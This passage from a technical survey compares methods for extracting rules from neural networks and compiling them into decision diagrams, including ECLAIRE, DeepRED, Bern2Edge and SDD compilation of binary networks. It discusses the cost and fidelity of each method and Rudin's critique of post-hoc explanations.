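The parity result did not carry over to networks that had learned the task from examples. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained fully connected networks of the same shape, and the extracted rules were never more than 50% accurate on unseen inputs. Most of the logic was in the rules linking the inputs to the first hidden layer, and these rules depended on most of the inputs. DeepRED had evidently relied on the orderly stages built into the original network.

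González and colleagues therefore tried to make trained networks tidier in two ways. Their pruning procedure removes one connection at a time and retrains the network, and restores the connection if accuracy falls by more than 1%. It starts where the fewest connections have already gone, so that the remaining ones are spread evenly. Their other procedure, polarisation, pushes each unit's output towards −1 or 1, the ends of its range. If a is the average size of a unit's output, ignoring its sign, the procedure adds a multiple of

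ρ log(ρ/a) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − a)), with ρ = 0.99

to the error that training tries to reduce. This penalty is zero when a is 0.99 and grows as the outputs move towards the middle of the range.

They tested both on 20 Boolean functions with six to fourteen inputs, using networks with three hidden layers that had learned each function perfectly. One function was true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ were all true, or if x₂ was true and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ were all false. In the rules from the ordinary network, one condition on a hidden unit needed five different combinations of inputs. After polarisation and pruning, every condition on the first hidden layer needed only one combination, which involved at most two inputs.

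Retraining made little difference to accuracy when DeepRED was given every input combination. When it was given only a quarter of them, the rules from pruned networks predicted the rest more accurately than C4.5 did on 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, DeepRED had no significant advantage over C4.5. But pruning also concentrated the logic in fewer units, which made rules that allowed only one threshold per unit much less accurate unless polarisation came before pruning.

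Every version still scored 50% or less on parity. Retraining is also of limited use to an auditor, because the rules describe the retrained network rather than the one already in service.

### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. Their method, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

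1. Label every training example with the network's answer.
2. For each hidden layer separately, fit rules that predict this answer from the layer's activations. The tests used C5.0, the successor to C4.5.
3. Take the complete "if" part of each rule and record which training examples satisfy it. Fit new rules that predict this directly from the inputs.
4. Give the new rules the conclusion of the rule they replace, and pool the rules from all layers. When several apply to an input, the majority decides.

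If a rule has two conditions and DeepRED finds 10 rules for one and 20 for the other, it has to write 10 × 20 = 200 rules. ECLAIRE fits a single tree to both conditions together, so it gets only as many rules as that tree provides. If two separate rules need 10 and 20 replacements, the total is 10 + 20 = 30.

The drawback is that ECLAIRE never describes one hidden layer in terms of the layer before it. On the hand-built parity network, it would probably lack DeepRED's advantage, because predicting "u and not v" directly from the inputs is almost as hard as predicting parity itself.

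With N training examples, d hidden layers and at most m units in any layer, ECLAIRE's running time with C5.0 grows no faster than dN³m. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially with network depth and training set size.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. In the XOR task, each example has ten features between 0 and 1, and its class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Two tasks classify breast tumours from gene activity, one by receptor status and the other by tissue type. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics tasks, and the last task is to recognise capital letters. In the tables, "tree" means C5.0 trained to predict the network's outputs from its inputs alone. DeepRED also uses C5.0.

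| Task | Tree fidelity | DeepRED fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | Tree rules | DeepRED rules | ECLAIRE rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% | 88.1% | 91.4% | 1 | 9,150 | 87 |
| Tumour receptor | 93.0% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 22 | 4,141 | 48 |
| Tumour tissue | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 13 | 599 | 30 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 81.0% | 87.4% | 58 | 5,143 | 396 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 151 | 263 | 1,485 |
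| Letters | 60.3% | 4.1% | 55.7% | 468 | 16,203 | 1,219 |

| Task | Tree time | DeepRED time | ECLAIRE time | Tree memory | DeepRED memory | ECLAIRE memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.2 s | 391 s | 4 s | 308 MB | 20,393 MB | 524 MB |
| Tumour receptor | 21 s | 329 s | 61 s | 1,661 MB | 13,262 MB | 9,519 MB |
| Tumour tissue | 17 s | 523 s | 54 s | 311 MB | 1,818 MB | 4,754 MB |
| MAGIC | 3 s | 708 s | 58 s | 890 MB | 11,730 MB | 1,278 MB |
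| MiniBooNE | 87 s | 3,983 s | 2,931 s | 17,608 MB | 22,378 MB | 3,556 MB |
| Letters | 5 s | 2,849 s | 473 s | 1,510 MB | 46,060 MB | 2,802 MB |

REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, had about the same fidelity and was faster, but was still slower than ECLAIRE. On the larger tasks, both older methods finished within six hours only when the researchers limited how far the trees could grow. This limit explains why DeepRED's rule set for MiniBooNE was short but unfaithful.

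Substitution can produce far more rules than a task needs, as it did on XOR. Two rules with two conditions each, plus a default answer, describe XOR exactly, but DeepRED averaged 9,150 rules. The number also varied widely between training samples, with a standard deviation of about 16,000. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this variation arises because small changes in the sample change the trees, and substitution then multiplies the differences.

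ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED, but its advantage over a single tree is much smaller. On datasets other than XOR, it gained at most two percentage points of fidelity over the tree and used two to ten times as many rules. On the letters data it did worse than the tree. Adding the inputs as a further layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity on letters to 64.7%, but switching to CART, another standard tree program, made far more difference, with ECLAIRE reaching 85.3% and a single tree 85.2%.

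All these figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data. The tissue figures are also not very informative, since 91.3% of the tumours are of one type. Always predicting that type would be 91.3% accurate, compared with 88.9% for ECLAIRE's rules.

### How well rules describe each layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked how well M-of-N rules can describe each layer of an image network on its own. They chose a threshold for each unit and its inputs, sorted the inputs by the size of their weights, and tried every M-of-N rule over the first N inputs. For n inputs this means testing about n² rules. They then picked the rule R with the lowest value of

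E(R) + β × C(R)

where E is the share of examples on which the rule gets the unit wrong, C measures its complexity, and β sets how much complexity matters. Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would have if written out as plain conjunctions. A "5 of 13" rule would have 6,435 and a "3 of 4" rule only 12. (C takes the logarithm of this number and divides it by the largest value possible for that many inputs.)

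For one unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was "5 of 13". A moderate penalty on complexity reduced it to "3 of 4" and raised the error by about 70%. A heavy penalty left a single condition, with five times the original error.

The main tests used networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns across the image, then a layer of 128 units and an output layer. Only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. With a small penalty on complexity, its rules were 98.7% accurate for digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. With ten digits, a rule that always answers "not a 7" is right about 90% of the time, so the digit figure is less impressive than it looks.

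The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe, and even the most complex rules left substantial errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs each have too little effect to appear in a rule but have a large effect together. A better search might find better rules, but on small networks CORELS, which finds optimal rule lists, was at most about three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity.

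In these tests, each layer's rules were applied to the true values from the previous layer, so errors could not build up. Errors would build up in a complete chain of rules from pixels to answer, so such a chain looks unpromising for this kind of network. Rules for the output layer can still be useful, but they refer to hidden units that need some other explanation.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also replaced the output layer of the digit network with rules and tested the result on 1,000 images altered to fool the original. The original network misclassified all of them, while the version with rules classified 376 correctly. This is promising for a classifier, but the rules therefore fail to reproduce a weakness an auditor would want to know about.

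### Evolved rules and redesigned networks in 2026

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) named their method NeuroRule, but it works quite differently from the 1990s method of the same name. It starts with a population of 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining and altering them at random. Rule sets that agree more often with the network are more likely to survive. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

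The researchers tested it on three medical datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. They trained each network on patients with typical measurements and kept those with extreme measurements for testing. To simulate no longer having the original data, they also drew random values within each feature's range and labelled them with the network's predictions. The table gives accuracy against the true diagnosis when 90% of patients counted as typical.

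| Patients | Network | Rules | Short rules | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical | 97.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 88.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| Heart disease, typical | 88.0% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 83.3% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 74.4% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Diabetes, typical | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.7% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.6% |

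Favouring short rules cut the average number of conditions from 73 to 2 for breast cancer, from 75 to 7 for heart disease and from 101 to 14 for diabetes, with little loss of accuracy. Working without the original data lowered accuracy on typical patients by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points across all the splits. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor predictions in regions not covered by its training data.

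The researchers don't report fidelity, although they designed the method to maximise it. It can't have been very high everywhere. For heart patients with extreme measurements, the rules were ten percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least one in ten of these patients. The network may also have contributed little. When the researchers evolved short rules from the patients' data without a network, the results were more accurate in 10 of 18 comparisons.

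Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, changed the network itself to make extraction easier. They trained a new network whose activation functions are adjustable curves called Bernstein polynomials, either from scratch or to imitate an existing network. The points where a curve turns or changes its bend divide a unit's range into bands. For a unit in the first hidden layer, each band gives a condition of the form

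lower limit ≤ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + bias ≤ upper limit

The program combines a few such conditions into a rule, selects rules that cover many examples and nearly always agree with the new network, and uses a small decision tree for the remaining inputs.

On MAGIC, the imitating network gave 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions and 84.4% accuracy, while ECLAIRE needed 396 rules with 3.8 conditions for 84.6%. The conditions are not comparable, because each of ECLAIRE's tests one feature, while each of the imitating network's tests a weighted sum of up to three. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also report higher fidelity than ECLAIRE, 91.8% against 89.4%, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave ECLAIRE's fidelity as 87.4% on MAGIC and 89.4% on tumour tissue. More importantly, the 91.8% measures agreement with the Bernstein network, so it doesn't show how well the rules describe the original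 network.

The costs of these methods compare as follows, for d hidden layers, N examples and at most m units per layer.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | a tree for each condition in each layer | combinations of rules at each substitution | can be exponential in depth and N | all merged rules; often over 10,000 MB | not in general |
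| ECLAIRE | trees for each layer and each rule found there | training examples | up to about dN³m with C5.0 | 524–9,519 MB in tests | no |
| M-of-N rules by layer | a threshold for each unit and its inputs | about n² rules for a unit with n inputs | n² rules tested on every example | the recorded activations | no |
| NeuroRule (2026) | a population of rule sets | real or random examples | about 20,000 rule sets tested on every example | the population | no |
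| Bern2Edge | a new network and a small tree | combinations of bands, with most discarded early | training plus a limited search | the candidate rules | no |

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell when. By this standard, ECLAIRE's rules are wrong in about one case in 19 for tumour receptors and one in eight for MAGIC.

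Rudin also argues that even an explanation with high fidelity may rely on different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The XOR experiment gives some support to this worry. DeepRED's rules had a fidelity of 88%, yet many of them depended heavily on the eight features irrelevant to the answer, which ECLAIRE's rules rarely did.

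She recommends training a readable model from the start. For data with meaningful features, she finds that such models are often as accurate as neural networks. CORELS produced three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many models are usually about equally accurate, so one of them is probably readable. A plausible explanation of a black box can discourage people from looking for a readable model.

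According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics in medicine go further and argue that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the network's actual reasoning is a matter of chance. This is a fair warning about methods that fit only the network's outputs, but it is too strong for methods that look inside the network. On the hand-built parity network, for example, DeepRED's intermediate rules reproduced the stages exactly.

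One defence of extraction is that the rules can replace the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest using them as models themselves, so that only their accuracy matters and not their fidelity to the network. On three of the six tasks, ECLAIRE's rules were more accurate than C5.0 rules learned directly from the data (84.6% against 81.6% on MAGIC), so training a network first can sometimes give more accurate rules. Rules can also be easier to verify. On MAGIC, Gamal El-Din and colleagues added small errors to the inputs, up to 5% of each feature's standard deviation. They could prove that the answer would stay the same for 42.7% of the tested inputs with the rules, but for only 16.0% with the Bernstein network. Replacing the network largely follows Rudin's advice, though, since people would use a readable model and the network would only help to train it.

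A better reply for someone who must keep the network is that not every extracted rule is an approximation. Thrun's interval method, for example, proves every rule it accepts. Such a rule is never wrong where it applies, but the network is still needed for the cases the rule doesn't cover. Complete and exact descriptions are also possible, but they can be far too long to read, as the 1,024 conditions for eight-input parity suggest. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest against rule sets that give an answer for every case without marking which answers are reliable, as nearly all the rule sets in these experiments do.

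## Exact conversion of binary networks into decision diagrams (2011–2026)

A network whose inputs and units are all 0 or 1 computes a Boolean function, so a truth table describes it exactly. The table doubles in length with each added input, but a decision diagram can hold the same information in far less space. The diagram is guaranteed to give the same output as the network for every combination of inputs, which is generally not true of rule sets extracted from deep networks.

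### Storing a truth table without listing it

A decision diagram is a decision tree that stores identical subtrees only once. Most of this work uses the ordered form, in which every path tests the inputs in the same order. The tree for the example unit, which fires when 2a + 2b + c − d exceeds 2.5, follows the order a, b, c, d. It has seven tests, but the tests on c and d appear twice, once for "a and not b" and once for "b and not a". Storing that pair once leaves five tests.

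| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. a? | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2. b? | fires | go to 4 |
| 3. b? | go to 4 | does not fire |
| 4. c? | go to 5 | does not fire |
| 5. d? | does not fire | fires |

A diagram is fully reduced when no two tests are identical and no test has two branches leading to the same place. For a given variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two networks that give the same answer on every input have the same reduced diagram.

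Parity shows how much space this can save. With eight inputs, it takes 128 rules with 1,024 conditions in total. A diagram needs only 15 tests, one for the first input and two for each of the others, because it only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Each of the 128 rules is still in the diagram as a path that ends in "fires", so writing them all out loses the saving.

### Compiling one threshold unit

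Building the full truth table and then merging its branches would take 2ⁿ steps for n inputs. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster method for units with whole-number weights. Once the first few inputs are set, the method only needs to track how much the other inputs must still contribute to reach the unit's threshold. Branches that need the same contribution can share everything that follows.

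The example unit fires when its sum is at least 3, because the sum is always a whole number. The method then works as follows:

1. Before any test, the inputs must contribute 3.
2. If a is true, the others must contribute 1. If a is false, they must still contribute 3.
3. After b, the remaining need is −1 if both a and b are true, 1 if exactly one is true, and 3 if neither is.
4. Together, c and d contribute between −1 and 1. They always meet a need of −1 and never meet a need of 3, so only the branches that need 1 require more tests, and they share them.
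5. If c is true, the need falls to 0, and the unit fires if d is false. If c is false, the unit can't fire.

This gives the same five tests without going through the 16 rows. In general, the diagram has at most about nW tests, where W is the size of the threshold plus the sizes of all the weights. Larger weights allow more distinct needs, so fewer branches merge.

With real-valued weights, two branches seldom have exactly the same need. An algorithm that Chan and Darwiche published in 2003 has a bound of about 2^(n/2) tests for n inputs. Halfway through the inputs there are at most 2^(n/2) branches, and after that there are too few combinations of the remaining inputs to distinguish many more needs. For 50 inputs, the bound is about 34 million tests, compared with about 10¹⁵ rows in the truth table. For 256 inputs, it is about 3 × 10³⁸ tests.

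Rounding the weights makes larger units manageable. Shi and colleagues trained single units on 256 black-and-white pixels to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Accuracy was around 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. Every extra digit makes W about ten times larger, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The diagram is exact for the rounded unit, which may differ from the original on some inputs.

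Units with equal weights are the easiest to convert. A unit that fires when at least half of its 50 inputs are true has about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ separate rules, but a decision diagram can represent it with 25 × 26 = 650 tests because it only records how many inputs have been true so far.

The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. In the order a, c, b, d, the example unit needs seven tests instead of five, because fewer branches can be merged after the first two. The difference can be far greater in a network that has ten pairs of inputs and fires when both members of any pair are true. Testing the two members of each pair together takes 20 tests. Testing the first member of every pair before any second member takes 2,046, because the diagram needs a separate branch for each combination of the first members' values.

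Twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and finding the best order is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. According to *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023), Shi and colleagues try several random orders and keep the smallest diagram.

### Diagrams built from training examples

*Extracting Rules From Neural Networks as Decision Diagrams* (Chorowski and Zurada, 2011) used diagrams earlier, but for a less ambitious purpose. Its method, LORE, takes an ordinary trained network with categorical inputs and rewrites it in an equivalent form. From this form, LORE derives a partial rule for each training example, covering that example and similar cases. It then merges the partial rules into one diagram and converts the diagram into a logical expression.

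The diagram can also return "unknown". If the example unit's training examples included only cases where a and b were both true or both false, LORE might produce the rules "if a and b, the unit fires" and "if neither, it does not", and leave the other cases undetermined. This partly meets Rudin's complaint that users can't tell which of an explanation's answers to trust. But Chorowski and Zurada require the rules to match the network only on the training examples, so a definite answer for any other input may still be wrong.

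In their tests, extraction time grew in proportion to the network's training time. They also published a method that builds a diagram from the top down. Tang and colleagues put its worst-case time at n × 2^(2n), longer than listing the truth table takes.

### Compiling a whole network

Shi and colleagues compile a whole network in four steps:

1. Compile each unit into a decision diagram.
2. Turn each diagram into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A test on x becomes "x and whatever follows yes, or not x and whatever follows no".
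3. Connect the circuits in the same way as the units in the network.
4. Compile the combined circuit into a sentential decision diagram, or SDD.

The combined circuit is exact after the third step, but it still contains the hidden units, and many questions about it are as hard to answer as they are for the network. The last step removes the hidden units. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, give a small example with three inputs and three hidden units:

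- h₁ fires when at least two of "not x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" hold;
- h₂ fires when at least two inputs are false;
- h₃ fires when at least two inputs are true;
- the output fires when at least two of "h₁", "h₂" and "not h₃" hold.

Since h₂ and "not h₃" always have the same value, they determine the output and h₁ has no effect. The final formula is true exactly when at most one of the three inputs is true. Substituting rules layer by layer would first have produced a much longer expression, as it did in Bertossi and León's working.

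An ordinary diagram branches on one input at a time, whereas an SDD can branch on a condition about several. For the example unit, one branching point is enough for a and b together:

| Condition on a and b | What remains |
|---|---|
| both true | fires |
| exactly one true | fires if c and not d |
| neither true | does not fire |

For any input, exactly one of the conditions holds, and the two columns share no input variables. Ordered decision diagrams are a special case of SDDs, and SDDs can be exponentially smaller.

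The compiler works through the circuit gate by gate. Combining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s × t. The SDD can still grow exponentially over a long series of such steps, so a network made of small units does not always have a small SDD.

### What the diagrams showed about digit networks

Shi and colleagues applied this to 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits, with each pixel either black or white. A truth table for these inputs would have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, rows. Each network had to distinguish two digits. It passed a 3 × 3 filter over the image to get a 7 × 7 grid, then a 2 × 2 filter over that to get a 3 × 3 grid, and fed those nine values into one output unit.

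| Digits | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 and 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 and 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

The researchers don't report compile times. They trained the networks with sigmoid units and then replaced these with step units, so the SDDs are exact only for the altered networks. The change may be small. When Tang and colleagues did the same with a similar network, its accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%.

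The two networks for 1s and 2s had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Shi and colleagues compared their robustness, the smallest number of pixel flips that changes a network's answer for a given image. To find the average over all possible images, they took the set of images that get one answer and removed those that a single flip would take out of the set. They repeated this on the remaining set until it was empty, then did the same for the other answer. An image's robustness is the number of the round that removes it. In the example unit, the first round removes five of the six firing rows. The second removes the sixth, with a, b and c true and d false, so its robustness is 2.

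| Robustness, in pixels | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest for any image | 27 | 13 |

The networks differ by little more than one percentage point in accuracy, but by a factor of three in average robustness. That average covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and Tang and colleagues consider it of little practical use because nearly all of them are random patterns of dots. On the test images, the first network is still more robust, but only by a factor of 1.7.

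The SDD for 0s and 1s also yielded exact rules. For one image of a 0, the shortest rule was that if three particular pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues then set those other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. A surrogate fitted to ordinary images could easily miss such a rule, because those images rarely combine the three white pixels with the shape of a 1.

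They also found pixels that never affected the network's output. Some lay at the edges, where the filters did not reach. Another block, nearer the middle, fed only one unit in the second layer, and the output did not depend on that unit.

### Questions that become cheap

With a diagram, we can answer questions in one pass through its nodes that would otherwise require the whole truth table. To count the inputs that make the example unit fire, we work backwards from the last test, averaging the fractions of firing inputs on the two branches at each test. The unit fires for half of the inputs that reach the test on d and a quarter of those that reach the test on c. The fractions for the two tests on b are 5/8 and 1/8. They average to 3/8 at a, so the unit fires for six of the 16 rows.

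| Question | Time once the diagram exists |
|---|---|
| How many inputs get this answer? | proportional to the size of the diagram |
| How many flips would change the answer for this input? | proportional to its size |
| Does the network ever use this input? | proportional to its size |
| Can turning this input on ever change the answer in both directions? | polynomial in its size |
| How robust is the network on average? | can still be exponential |

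It is just as simple to check a rule such as "if a and b, the unit fires". We follow only the "yes" branches for a and b, and the rule holds if no path reaches "does not fire".

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, explains that finding the complete reason for a decision also takes time proportional to the size of a suitable diagram. The complete reason is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and uses only facts that are true of the case. If a, b, c and d are all true, the complete reason why the example unit fires is "a and b". If d is false instead, the complete reason is that at least two of a, b and "c and not d" hold.

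Bertossi and León used compilation to calculate Shap scores, a popular measure of how much each feature contributed to a decision. A feature's score is the average change in the expected answer when its value becomes known, taken over all sets of other features that might already be known. With 13 features, as in their test on Californian house prices, each score involves 2¹² = 4,096 such sets. The calculation takes polynomial time on the compiled circuit if the features are statistically independent. Using the circuit was far faster than calculating the scores from the network's outputs, and the scores matched. Compilation can be slow, but each network needs it only once.

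These questions matter because people often can't read the diagram itself, so it works better as something to query than as a set of rules. The SDD for 0s and 1s is exact on all 2²⁵⁶ images, but nobody could learn much by following its 28,735 edges. Its nodes may also stand for conditions that mean nothing to a person. Even the answers can be too long, and Darwiche acknowledges that some complete reasons are too complex to interpret.

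### Learning, counting and boosting

Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, also compiled binarized networks, whose weights are restricted to −1 and +1, into diagrams. In the same year, Shih, Darwiche and Choi published a method that learns the diagram from queries, much as L* learns an automaton. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, looks for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. Unlike the equivalence check for recurrent networks, this check can be conclusive, because the number of inputs is fixed. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, describe the method as limited to toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs and five hidden units.

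Zhang and colleagues compile the units directly. If inputs and weights are all −1 or +1, each input that agrees with its weight adds 1 to the sum and each of the others subtracts 1. The unit therefore fires when at least

k = (n − bias)/2, rounded up,

of its n inputs agree with their weights. Every unit is thus an M-of-N rule, and its diagram needs at most k × (n − k + 1) tests. With 784 inputs and k = 392, that is 154,056.

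To limit the work further, their program usually considers only part of the input space, such as all images within a few pixel flips of a given one. It compiles one layer at a time, using only the combinations of values that the previous layer can produce, and produces one diagram per class. About 16 billion images are within four flips of a given 784-pixel image, and the diagrams can give the exact number of these that the network misclassifies.

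The program handled networks with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and four internal blocks, with a limit of eight hours per compilation. It was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than the leading approximate counting method. Its answers are exact, but a rule it finds for one region may not hold outside that region.

Tang and colleagues avoided having to choose an order in advance. Their method adds one layer of tests at a time, choosing the input that best separates the cases that fire from those that don't. It then merges branches in which similar shares of the cases fire, and continues until no errors remain. An input may appear in more than one layer. The size of the diagram is at most of the order of

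(n²/ρ⁴) × ln(1/ρ)

where ρ, the margin, measures how far the unit's total stays from the threshold, relative to the size of its weights. The resulting diagrams are small if the margin is large, but the method has to go through all 2ⁿ inputs of each unit. It therefore adds a data structure and searches exhaustively as well.

They tested it on ten networks for telling 0s from 1s. The table gives averages, with the time needed to measure robustness on sample images after building the circuits.

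| How the units were compiled | Gates in the circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' method | 3,226 | 4,908 s |
| An earlier boosting method | 4,283 | 7,654 s |
| Ordered diagrams, real weights | 5,093 | 6,412 s |
| Ordered diagrams, weights rounded to two digits | 45,150 | over 10 hours |

Rounding is probably not as bad as the last row suggests. By the halfway argument above, a fully merged diagram for a nine-input unit has at most 57 tests, whatever its weights. The size of these circuits suggests that many identical branches remained unmerged.

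The costs of the methods compare as follows, for n inputs.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, real weights | a decision diagram | distinct needs | up to about n × 2^(n/2) | up to about 2^(n/2) tests | yes |
| One unit, whole-number weights | a decision diagram | distinct needs | about nW | about nW tests | yes, but not for weights before rounding |
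| LORE | a decision diagram | training examples | proportional to training time in tests | the partial rules and the diagram | only on training examples |
| Whole network to SDD | a circuit and an SDD | nothing directly | can be exponential | 203–5,900 nodes in tests | yes, for step units |
| BDD4BNN | one diagram per class | values each layer can produce | up to 8 hours allowed | can be exponential | yes, within the chosen region |
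| Boosting, one unit | a diagram with repeated inputs | all 2ⁿ inputs | 2ⁿ times a polynomial in 1/ρ | all inputs, plus the diagram | yes |

All of these methods require binary or categorical inputs. ReLU networks with real-valued inputs have no finite truth table, so exact methods for them have to list linear regions instead.

### Networks trained to be read as formulas

The networks in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* need no diagram if training succeeds, because their weights can be translated directly into logic. Truth values lie between 0 and 1, and the basic operations are

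not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and bias, then replaces any total below 0 with 0 and any total above 1 with 1. The translation is exact if every weight is −1, 0 or +1 and the bias has one of two values. With p weights of +1 and q weights of −1, a bias of 1 − p means "and", and a bias of q means "or". Inputs with a weight of −1 are negated. For example, a unit that computes a + b − d − 1 has p = 2 and a bias of −1, so it means "a and b and not d".

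The example unit fails this strict condition because two of its weights are 2. A unit that fires when at least two of three inputs are true also fails, even though its weights can all be 1, because its bias of −1 fits neither case. A network can still express such rules by combining several units. For the example, one unit for each of its three rules and a fourth to join them with "or" would be enough.

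When a unit fails the condition, the program tries every way of splitting it into units with two inputs and keeps the version closest to the original. It measures closeness as

λ = exp(−average absolute error)

over a grid of truth values, so λ is 1 when the two agree at every point of the grid. With m inputs and g values for each, the grid has g^m points. Exhaustive search therefore returns as soon as direct reading fails.

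Most of the difficulty is in training. The paper compares three ways of pushing weights towards whole numbers, with ten trials of each on six datasets. Two always produced whole-number weights, but their units often failed the condition on the bias. The third, a second-order method called Levenberg–Marquardt, used shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. The units that join the input and output can always be read as "and" or "or" if their biases reach −1 or 0. This method produced whole-number weights in all ten trials on the third MONK's problem, nine on heart disease and none on breast cancer.

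The best result was a formula for the third MONK's problem, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one value of that attribute. It classified 97.2% of test cases correctly, the same share as Alexander and Mozer's network and rules, but the method that produced it averaged only 71.4% over ten trials. On the mushroom data, all three methods averaged 66–67%, whereas the rule that Liu and colleagues extracted from ordinary networks classified 99.7% of cases correctly.

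According to the paper, only the MONK's formula needed no approximation, but by the paper's own condition, a formula for heart disease needed none either. That formula uses five of 22 features and reached 85% accuracy on 61 patients. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where the same training method scored exactly 60% on the same task in all ten trials.

Where the condition holds, reading the formula takes only one pass through the units. The price is lower accuracy, at least on these datasets.

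## Listing every linear region of a ReLU network (2018–2026)

A program can describe a ReLU network exactly by listing its activation patterns and the linear function the network computes for each. However, a network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

### One region worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units in two layers:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(x − y)

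h₃ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1)

The output is h₃ − 2, and the network accepts an input when the output is positive. To find one region, suppose that all three units are active:

1. An active ReLU passes on its total unchanged, so h₁ = x + y − 2 and h₂ = x − y. This requires x + y > 2 and x > y.
2. Substituting both into the third unit's total gives (x + y − 2) − 2(x − y) + 1 = 3y − x − 1. The unit is active only if 3y − x > 1.
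3. The output is therefore 3y − x − 3 wherever all three inequalities hold.

For example, at x = 3 and y = 2.5, the hidden units output 3.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The network's output is therefore 1.5, which matches the formula. The other seven patterns need the same few steps, with each inactive unit contributing 0.

| h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | empty | – |
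| off | off | on | x + y ≤ 2 and x ≤ y | −1 |
| off | on | off | x + y ≤ 2 and x − y ≥ 0.5 | −2 |
| off | on | on | x + y ≤ 2 and 0 < x − y < 0.5 | 2y − 2x − 1 |
| on | off | off | empty | – |
| on | off | on | x + y > 2 and x ≤ y | x + y − 3 |
| on | on | off | x + y > 2, x > y and 3y − x ≤ 1 | −2 |
| on | on | on | x + y > 2, x > y and 3y − x > 1 | 3y − x − 3 |

The output can be positive in only two of these regions. Once we drop the conditions that others already imply, two rules describe exactly what the network accepts:

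- if x ≤ y and x + y > 3, the network accepts;
- if x > y and 3y − x > 3, the network accepts.

The two regions with an output of −2 touch each other, so some definitions count them as one linear region and others as two.

In a larger network, the same substitution becomes a product of matrices. With two hidden layers, and leaving out the biases, the output is

W₃A₂W₂A₁W₁x

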